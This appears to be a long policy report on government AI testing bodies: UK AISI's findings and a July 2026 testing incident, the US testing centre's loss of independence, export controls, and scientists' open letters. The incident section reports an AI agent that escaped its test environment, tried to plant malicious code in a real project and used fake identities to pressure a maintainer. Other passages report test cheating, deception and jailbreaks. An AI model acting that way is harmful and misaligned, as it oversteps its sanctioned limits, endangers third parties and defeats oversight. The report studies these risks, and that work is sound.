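The public learns less, because the *Trends Report* does not name models or companies and AISI withholds the details of its most dangerous tasks to prevent misuse. AISI has published results for some named models, however. In late 2024 it issued joint reports with its American counterpart on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and in 2026 it reported on the cybersecurity skills of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

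### What two years of testing showed

The *Trends Report* was AISI's first public summary of its tests, and covered models released up to October 2025. These are some of the changes it found:

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on cybersecurity tasks for someone with little experience | Just over 10% (early 2024) | 50% (2025) |
| Success on software tasks that take a person an hour or more | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
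| Success on simplified tasks that a model would need to copy itself across the internet | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% (summer 2025) |
| Time an expert needed to defeat safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

AISI also tested whether models help people without scientific training. In one study, non-experts who used a frontier model to write instructions for a difficult virology procedure had 4.7 times the odds (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) of producing a feasible plan compared with people who had only the internet.

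AISI found a way round the safeguards of every system it tested, though some had become much harder to defeat. More capable models were hardly any better at resisting attack. In one comparison, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted. AISI concluded that protection depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into it, so a government can't assume that safeguards will improve as models do.

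A company could run many of these tests on its own models, but AISI had applied similar tests to systems from competing developers, some of them before release. Companies rarely show unreleased models to rivals, so a public body can learn things about the industry that no single company knows.

These figures are about a year old. The *Trends Report* estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months, but in May 2026 AISI reported that the doubling time had shortened and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

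### A study of political persuasion

AISI's best-known academic work, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science* in December 2025. The team, from AISI and four universities, ran three experiments with over 76,000 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with political statements before and after talking with one of 19 models, which tried to change their minds about one of 707 issues. The researchers compared participants' final opinions with those of people who had no such conversation.

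When the researchers told models simply to be persuasive, the conversations moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points on average. Telling the models to use plenty of facts and evidence raised this to 10.6. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point. A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

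A model's size affected its persuasiveness less than how its developers had trained it. The researchers estimated that ten times as much training compute would add about 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect, but two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5. They also had a small open model write at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched or exceeded that of one version of the much larger GPT-4o. A government that monitored only the largest models would miss small models made more persuasive in this way.

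The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* cautions that this doesn't mean false claims persuade people better than true ones. A model that has to produce many facts may run out of reliable ones. It is also unclear whether people would have long, fact-filled political conversations with a chatbot if nobody paid them.

Public research was especially useful here because, as Strauss and colleagues had found, leading companies and universities had published very few papers on AI's influence on behaviour. The public research also didn't require access to unreleased models.

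### How far behind are open models?

Anyone, including attackers, can download an open-weight model, so defenders have until such models catch up with the best closed ones to prepare. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated this gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in AISI's internal tests of 2025 models.

AISI gave the models 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each, and a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In the long attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. A long attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with Opus 4.5.

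This comparison covers only two open models and one kind of ability. AISI ran the main tests of short tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, which its own research had shown can hide what models can do. However, the same closed models remained the closest matches at 50 million. The larger uncertainty is that the closed models in the comparison came out before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest advances AISI had seen. Later in July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that another Chinese model was still well below the newest closed ones.

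### Inspect, the testing software

Much of AISI's influence comes from software it gives away. Inspect, which it released in spring 2024, provides the parts that most tests of a model need. It can question the model, let the model use tools over many steps, and have another model grade the answers. A small institute that uses Inspect doesn't have to build these parts itself, and others can repeat its tests more easily.

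The AI Security Institute says over 50 people had contributed to Inspect by November 2024 and more than 240 by June 2026. Manifund's *Inspect Evals*, written by the maintainers of a collection of tests built on Inspect, lists the American testing centre and METR among the collection's users.

Apollo Research, a private evaluator, also chose Inspect over its own software. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains that Apollo wanted to support open tools, although its own software fitted its needs more closely and the switch would give it less control over design decisions. Since Apollo had a working alternative, its choice is good evidence that Inspect is useful. It also shows a public institution leading in an area where it did not need to match the companies' spending.

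### The testing incident of July 2026

AISI's skill did not prevent a serious accident. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. An AI agent that was supposed to attack a simulated network had gone onto the internet and tried to get malicious code into a real, publicly used software project. It had created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code.

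AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Seventeen involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Unsanctioned actions occurred in about a fifth of the Mythos 5 runs, but the runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. AISI found no evidence of harm but conceded that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

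Some of the causes were AISI's own decisions. It had given the agents open access to the internet and switched off the companies' filters against cyberattacks, as testers commonly did to measure a model's full capabilities. It had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible without breaking the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to complete the task.

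AISI contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the tests. AISI admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved. It also had some warning, having reported on 21 July that it had found cheating in all its tests of cybersecurity skills.

*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the government's announcement of the *Trends Report*, had earlier said that no model in AISI's tests showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour. That may have been true in December 2025, but precautions based on it were out of date by July.

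Outsiders were critical. Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* took the incident as a sign of lax safeguards in agent testing generally. Willison (2026), a software developer, wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies". Pinsent Masons, a law firm, noted that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the developers' new tools. That seems unlikely, since AISI ran the test and much of what it published was embarrassing to AISI.

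OpenAI had made similar choices before the attack on Hugging Face earlier that month, so being public does not in itself make a laboratory safer.

AISI was open about what had gone wrong. By 5 August, eight days after the alert, it had published a summary and a 35-page technical report that named the models and described its own mistakes. It told GitHub, which hosted the software project, and worked with it to notify affected users. AISI was still investigating itself, as companies do after their own accidents, but it said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review.

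AISI also announced changes to its tests. Staff would have to justify internet access each time, and new controls would limit what an agent could reach. AISI would monitor tests as they ran and check that agents could solve their tasks in the intended way. On 1 October it reported on the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

AISI also learned from the accident. In September it published a new test of unsanctioned attacks, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated software projects more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. In October it replayed the original scenario and found that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less. This weakens the explanation that the model had mistaken the real world for a game. Few organisations could have done this research within three months, and it counts more in favour of AISI's competence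 than the accident counts against it.

### Seventeen days without assured access

AISI has no legal power to demand a model. It relies on voluntary agreements with companies, most of which are American, so the American government can also interfere. Earlier in 2026, that government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

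In September, Anthropic released its new model Mythos 5.1 only to a group of American organisations and did not give it to AISI. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched two versions of GPT-6. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

Politico reported on 24 September that this was because the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American officials had tested them. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The concern is plausible because a model that is good at finding weaknesses could expose American networks. But the request made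 Britain's access to new models depend on how quickly American officials finished their tests.

British ministers lobbied against the request. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI would keep its early access. He was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models but told Bloomberg that a country using someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

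Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. AISI had missed Mythos 5.1 before then, so the practical gap was probably longer. AISI could still do other research, and published its findings on GPT-6 Astra during the dispute, but it risked losing the chance to find a problem before a model's release, while the company could still fix it easily.

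AISI's lack of authority could also have limited what it learned, since no one had suggested that it was doing its work badly and a larger budget would not have helped. Even a British law requiring access might have left the companies facing conflicting demands from two governments.

### Is AISI too close to the companies, or too narrow?

Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked whether AISI was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew louder. One criticism is that AISI depends on the companies it examines, which could withdraw its access if it offended them. AISI has described one role of independent testers as being "a constructive partner to frontier AI developers", and several of its leaders came from those developers. It has a research partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared data and joint publications, and has reported closer collaboration with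 Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere.

The *Trends Report* doesn't name the models it describes, which gives this criticism some force. An expert needed ten minutes to defeat one model's safeguards and more than seven hours to defeat another's, but a hospital or bank deciding which model to buy can't tell which is which. AISI says the report was meant to show trends, not to compare developers. Anonymity may also make companies more willing to cooperate, though that is hard to verify.

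AISI's defenders can reply that nobody can test an unreleased model without working closely with the company that made it. AISI has also published unflattering results about named models, including Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, both from companies whose cooperation it needs. This is good evidence that AISI isn't captive to them, but it isn't conclusive, because outsiders can't see which findings AISI left out or what happened when a company ignored its advice.

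Critics also call AISI too narrow because it concentrates on dangers to national security and on loss of control, and no longer covers bias. Its *Trends Report* deliberately left out the more diffuse effects of AI on the economy and the environment. People who think safety research should start with discrimination or working conditions will find little of it at AISI.

AISI's work is broader than its name suggests. It surveyed 2,028 people in Britain and found that a third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the previous year. It also studied how users of companion chatbots reacted when a service went down, and many described symptoms of withdrawal. It has since studied fraud and run a pilot with a government unit on the future of work to examine whether AI makes people more productive.

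Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI should rely less on early access, help British testing firms grow, and do more research on subjects such as how to verify and trace what AI agents do. Supporting the firms would require a political decision to widen AISI's remit. They also warn against overstretching its technical staff, whom they consider its most important asset. Moving researchers to new subjects would leave fewer to test the next frontier model, and they may have only a few days to do it.

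## Why the American government's testing centre has struggled

Britain's AISI can lose access to new American models when officials in Washington object. The American centre is part of the government that raises those objections and has jurisdiction over the leading companies. But it had no major role in the Trump administration's decision to force Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, and during that year it lost two directors and much of its freedom to publish.

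### How the task changed

The US AI Safety Institute was created under President Biden to test frontier models and develop guidance on testing them. Elizabeth Kelly became its director in February 2024, and more than 280 organisations had joined its consortium by that December, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*.

The institute's job changed when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into CAISI in June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) presented the new centre as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that the new name reflected a real move away from safety towards standards and innovation.

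According to NIST's page for the centre, its tasks include serving as industry's main point of contact for testing within the government and looking for backdoors and covert foreign influence in the models of America's adversaries. Its own tests of dangerous abilities must be unclassified and focus on "demonstrable risks". That focus gives it less reason to study dangers nobody has yet demonstrated.

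The change to CAISSI in September 2026 mattered less. NIST's page now refers to "SI systems", but the centre still makes voluntary agreements with companies, tests models and helps develop standards.

### What it did well

Even with a small staff, the centre produced work that both parties in Congress wanted to read. It published several evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, including one of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, cited these as useful work in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026). The centre later assessed GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, and worked with AISI on Kimi K3. It has also published research on how AI agents cheat in evaluations.

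The centre also reached agreements with more companies. The James Madison Institute noted in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had supplied models for testing before release since 2024, and that other developers had joined them that month. Also in May, the Commerce Department removed without explanation the section of its website that described agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The removal doesn't show that the agreements ended, but it made them harder for outsiders to follow.

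OpenAI also urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, ABC News reported. OpenAI has its own interest in a cooperative federal tester, but it would have little reason to ask for a larger one if the centre's work were useless.

### The events of 2026

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct the centre, but dropped him within days. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that Burns was still completing the hiring process when the department selected Chris Fall instead, and that a department official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in another direction.

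Others say Burns was dismissed. The Democratic congressman Ro Khanna wrote to Lutnick that Burns "was ousted just four days into his tenure", and that many people, whom he does not name, blamed the administration's hostility towards Anthropic (Khanna, 2026). The Washington Post had reported a similar explanation, citing people familiar with the decision. Whichever account is right, the government turned away someone with recent experience at two frontier companies, the kind of expertise it has most trouble hiring.

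Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned on 20 July, about three months after his appointment, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Neither he nor the government gave a public reason at the time. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became the centre's acting head as well, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026).

In June, officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order, according to unnamed sources cited by The Wall Street Journal. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the Journal's report.

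The Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, wrote that Congress began asking about the missing reports in August. At least one senator, Ted Budd, had asked earlier, in a 30 June letter to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. His office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) framed the request as a way to protect America's competitive edge.

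Khanna made a narrower complaint in his letter of 13 August. He asked about the lack of a permanent director, and why the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation’s (CAISI) Lack*, 2026). The centre was therefore still publishing something. GLM-5.2 came out only on 16 June, and the assessment of Kimi K3 followed in July, so some work on Chinese models seems to have continued during the pause.

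In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The Information also reported that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre. If so, the White House became involved at about the time Burns was removed.

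On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who wanted to protect current staff from repercussions.

### Less independence or more influence?

Critics of the arrangement fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organisation, told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such posts. The lack of published rules on who may change a report adds to the danger, because staff have little basis for refusing when someone asks them to soften one.

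Supporters expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. A White House official told The Information that the centre's leaders should be closer to AI decisions, citing coordination problems with the Commerce Department. This argument has some merit, since Kratsios had already told Congress that the centre needed more resources, and an agency that nobody consults may have no effect even if it is independent.

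Closeness to a head of government need not ruin a testing body: AISI's first chair reported to the prime minister, and AISI has kept publishing unflattering results. But the American centre is known to have published two assessments after the June pause, both of Chinese models. An unfavourable public report on a leading American model would be good evidence that the White House had not compromised the centre's independence. Until one appears, the critics have the stronger argument about independence, though their opponents may still be right about influence.

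### Withdrawing a model without a public test

The 2 June executive order that led to the pause asks developers to give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before release. Earlier drafts asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

National security agencies build a classified benchmark of cyber abilities and set a threshold on it. A model that meets the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer is asked to share it. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the public has no definition of the term, so outsiders cannot tell which models it includes. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) says that a group led by the National Security Agency designs the framework. The testing centre has a role, but its assigned evaluations are unclassified,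 so other agencies do most of the measurement that decides which models are covered.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used a much blunter power, export controls, to bar every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from accessing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. Anthropic then took both models offline for everyone.

The reason was a jailbreak, apparently reported by Amazon. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an administration official said that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway, while Anthropic maintained that the government had explicitly approved the release. A published test could have helped settle the dispute by showing how hard the jailbreak was, what an attacker could do with it, and whether other companies' models were any safer.

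Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that no formal testing process or agreed threshold lay behind the decision. *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数*, an article by 张 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, likewise found that the centre had not played a central role. Lutnick lifted the controls around the end of June, once he was satisfied with Anthropic's safety plan. The administration gave outsiders no technical evidence for judging either the ban or its end, though intelligence agencies may have run secret tests, and a government facing an urgent threat may have to act before testing is finished.

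The legal basis was also doubtful. Under export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export. An essay in the Harvard Law Review says applying this to a chatbot is a stretch, partly because the law would have to cover "potential access" to answers the model has not yet produced. The government could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items. A Biden-era rule would have created a category for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

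Such interventions have drawbacks even when the danger is real. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, warns that unpredictable interruptions could push businesses and foreign governments towards cheaper Chinese models. A testing body with published thresholds would give these customers some notice.

### De facto licensing

The June order expressly rejects any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the government has created a licensing system anyway. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), his October analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, examines what remains unknown: which models the framework covers, who can read the framework, and whether participating companies may also share their models with foreign governments.

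Conner had argued this at greater length in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The paper argues that no single step amounted to a licence, but that companies learned from the export controls what might happen if they ignored a supposedly voluntary request. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, explaining that the government had asked it to. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a general launch.

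The government also influenced who could use the companies' models. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, cites a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now need official approval for the organisations that receive their restricted cybersecurity models. The White House calls participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagree. The approvals come through a programme called Gold Eagle, and CNBC noted that officials did not name the testing centre among the participating agencies.

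The worry about official discretion extends beyond the administration's critics on the left, such as Conner. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, had warned in May that a White House able to delay a release could extract concessions from companies, including over what their models may output.

*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, is more favourable. It argues that the classified benchmark is a firmer foundation for reviewing models than Biden's 2023 order provided, because any workable system of mandatory review would need a way to measure when a model has become dangerous. This is a fair point about the design of Trump's order, but the result is hard to assess because the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. A commentary in Semafor suggests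 there is little to hide yet, because the government is still working out how to evaluate these models.

"De facto licensing" describes OpenAI's experience well, since the company limited a release at the government's request and then waited for approval. But the phrase is too favourable in one respect, because applicants for an ordinary licence can usually read the requirements and appeal against a refusal. AI companies may know the private terms, but nobody else can check whether officials apply the same standard to each company.

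Even members of Congress were unsure whom to ask. On 3 August, five Democratic senators requested an explanation of the policy on access to advanced models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) is addressed to six senior officials, from the secretary of state to the White House chief of staff, none of whom ran the testing centre day to day.

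### One administration or a wider weakness?

If the centre's troubles were typical of public institutions, they should have been visible before Trump returned to office in January 2025. Some were.

| | Late 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Permanent director | Acting director, who also runs NIST |
| Annual funding | About $10 million | Up to $10 million |
| Access to unreleased models | By voluntary agreement | By voluntary agreement |
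| Founding law | None | None |
| Publications | Joint reports on named American models | Public model reviews paused in June, with some work on Chinese models afterwards |

The centre was small and legally weak from the start. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* argues that the government lacks the capacity to handle extreme risks from AI, and proposes secure computing facilities and more specialised staff. The government would still need both under a friendlier president.

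The imbalance between power and expertise already existed in 2024. In July of that year, the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concluded that a full system of oversight would almost certainly need new legislation, and identified export regulations as one of the more promising substitutes. A president who wanted to stop a dangerous model quickly would have had broad trade and emergency powers, but only a small institute to advise on when to use them.

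But the Biden administration had begun to correct this. Its 2023 order required developers to notify the government when they trained a model using more than a set amount of compute, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*. When Trump revoked the order, the government lost a source of information that did not depend on companies' goodwill. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, also blames the Trump administration's cuts to federal agencies for the government's limited ability to judge AI risks.

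The turnover of directors and the pause in publications were choices made in 2026. Neither happened at AISI, although it also lacks a founding law and relies on voluntary access. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* presents the June order as part of this administration's general preference for broad executive discretion over ordinary rules. An administration that prefers to decide case by case has less use for a public testing body, because published results and thresholds would make its decisions easier to challenge.

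Politics affects AISI too, as the changes to its name and remit showed, but the American centre was more exposed because its government was in open conflict with one of the main companies the centre tested. A president could quickly repair some of the damage without Congress, by appointing a director and letting the centre publish again. A guaranteed budget and a legal right to examine models would require legislation.

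## How scientists take part in the public debate

Politicians who decide how much money or power to give a testing body learn about the dangers of AI largely from scientists, who can reach them in three ways. In a public warning, scientists speak out or sign a short statement, and count on their reputations and numbers to get attention. In a collective assessment, a group of scientists reviews the published research and reports what is known, uncertain or disputed. Scientists also advise officials directly, for instance by testifying to a legislature or sitting on a committee, usually about a decision the officials have to make.

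The same scientist may sign public warnings, testify to lawmakers and lead international scientific assessments. Yoshua Bengio signed two of the best-known warnings about AI in 2023, and in July of that year he testified to a US Senate subcommittee alongside Dario Amodei and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. He now chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI.

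### Open letters from 2023 to 2026

Five of the main public statements show how the signers and their demands have changed:

| Date | Statement | Who signed | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter, organised by the non-profit Future of Life Institute | Over 30,000 people, including Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
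| May 2023 | Extinction statement, organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety | Researchers such as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority |
| June 2024 | "A Right to Warn" | 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Protection for employees who raise concerns about risk |
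| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Researchers including Bengio and Hinton, and many public figures | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
| July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier" | Over 1,200 employees of frontier companies | American support for tools to slow AI development |

No leading company met the pause letter's precise demand, and Musk founded a new AI company the same year. The heads of the companies did sign the extinction statement, partly because it required so little of them. Its organisers kept it to 22 words to avoid disagreement among the signers, according to techyes' *Top AI researchers and CEOs warn against ‘risk of extinction’*.

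By 2026 many of the people calling for a slowdown worked at the frontier companies. Fortune (2026) listed Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among those who signed "Pacing the Frontier". On the day of publication, akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) saved a copy of the list with 1,134 signatures: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and the rest from elsewhere. Almost a quarter were anonymous.

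The employees wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, and they acknowledged that no company was in a position to slow down alone. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so the letter was not simply staff putting pressure on their employers.

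### What the letters changed

When a government decision soon follows an open letter, the timing is only weak evidence that the letter caused it. In April 2023, a month after the pause letter, Britain announced funding for the taskforce that became AISI. But it had already promised such a taskforce in a foreign and defence policy review in March, before the letter appeared. In June, about a week after the extinction statement, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the Bletchley summit. Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May, before the statement appeared, so the statement's separate effect is hard to judge.

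The evidence is better when politicians refer to a letter themselves. In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act responded to the pause letter by calling for a world summit on AI, although they found parts of the letter alarmist. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in a major speech that September.

In August 2026, a week after the employees' letter appeared, the American congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026) endorsed it in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* and called for mandatory rules. He also cited recent cases in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked real organisations, which might have persuaded him without the letter. In all three cases the letter affected what politicians said, but it is much harder to identify a law that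 would not have passed without such a letter.

A long list of signatures does not show what most experts think, because a letter attracts people who already agree with it. In July 2026, more than 200 economists, AI researchers and Nobel laureates signed "We Must Act Now", a warning about AI and jobs. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) noted that The Wall Street Journal had surveyed 16 leading economists a month earlier. Eight expected AI to cause no net change in the number of jobs, five expected a net loss and three a net gain.

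### The International AI Safety Report

Scientists who disagree can deal with this problem by working on the same assessment. World leaders at Bletchley in 2023 asked for what became the International AI Safety Report. The British government commissioned it, and AISI houses its secretariat, according to AAP.

A team of more than 30 people led by Bengio writes the report. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. The team then sends a full draft to a group of senior researchers, reviewers from companies and civil society, and a panel of experts nominated by governments and international organisations. The writers decide which comments to accept. The panel gives only technical feedback, and no government has to approve the text.

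The senior advisers for the 2026 edition included Hinton and Russell, who have warned that AI could cause human extinction, but also Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who argues that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread gradually. The reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which could correct mistakes about their own systems but could not veto a finding. The published list of countries that nominated experts includes China but not the United States, where most of the frontier companies are based.

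Bengio and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the evidence. Criminals' use of AI for fraud and blackmail is well documented, for example, but there is little systematic data on how common or serious it is. Researchers also find it hard to judge how far practical obstacles still prevent people from making biological weapons with a model's help.

A model can score well on tests and still behave harmfully. In one study cited by Bengio and colleagues, researchers trained models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models. Many benchmarks also use multiple-choice questions, which a model can sometimes answer correctly by taking shortcuts.

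Some earlier gaps have narrowed. When the 2026 edition came out, Bengio said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". Researchers had since found early signs of deception and cheating in frontier models.

But the report goes out of date quickly. The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025, so it could not include Claude Mythos Preview or the attack on Hugging Face. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that this was why they had started publishing shorter updates between editions.

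### The UN panel and the climate panel

The UN General Assembly set up its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Fudan University describes the resolution that created it as separating scientific evidence from policy dialogue. The panel's 40 members come from every region and serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), they produced their first report in three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. The report represents their "broad consensus", so no member has to agree with every point.

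The UN panel studies opportunities as well as risks, and pays more attention to countries that do not build frontier models. Its report describes translation software that rendered "smallpox" as "syphilis" in Tigrinya, a language with seven to nine million speakers in Eritrea and Ethiopia. The panel also found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Governments and companies have created over 40 types of instrument for governing AI, but the panel found little evidence of how well they work. The panel is not allowed to examine military uses of AI.

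The usual model for such bodies is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. For the physical science volume of its latest full assessment, 234 authors dealt with more than 78,000 review comments. Government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line, with the scientists present to make sure it still matches the full report.

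| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Bletchley summit, 2023 | UN General Assembly, 2025 | Two UN agencies, 1988 |
| Main reports | About once a year, with shorter updates | Once a year, with shorter briefs | A full set usually every five to seven years |
| Main subject | New risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities and risks of AI, except military uses | Climate science, effects and responses |
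| Role of governments | Nominate experts who comment on the draft | Appoint the panel through the General Assembly | Comment on drafts and approve the summary line by line |

A government that has approved every sentence of an IPCC summary cannot easily dismiss the findings afterwards. But approval also lets governments influence what the summary includes. In 2014, they removed charts that compared the emissions of richer and poorer countries. The process is also too slow for an AI assessment. The latest full set of IPCC reports took about eight years, and eight years ago OpenAI had only just released its first GPT model. Both AI bodies have chosen speed over sentence-by-sentence approval, so governments have less reason to feel bound by their conclusions.

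None of the three bodies tells governments which policies to adopt, but the people who present their findings sometimes do. At the launch of the UN report, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments, "Do not wait", according to the United Nations (2026). The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reported Bengio's view that commercial and geopolitical interests largely control the direction of AI, and that the world needs a coordinated, democratic approach. These are political judgements, and a government that dislikes them may find it easier to dismiss the science too. The panel's next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the AI institute that Bengio founded.

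### Advice that changed a law

Scientists' influence is clearer in California than in any of the open letters. In September 2024 the governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. Scientists had disagreed about the bill in public, with Bengio and Hinton supporting it and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford opposing it. Newsom then asked Li and two other experts to lead a working group on frontier models.

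The group's report in June 2025 recommended more transparency, an incident reporting system and whistleblower protection. State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, amended his new bill, SB 53, to follow the recommendations, and Newsom signed it that September. The report's effect on the bill can be traced because Wiener explained the changes and the versions from before and after the report are public. The "Right to Warn" letter had called for employee protection a year earlier, but its effect on the law is much harder to trace.

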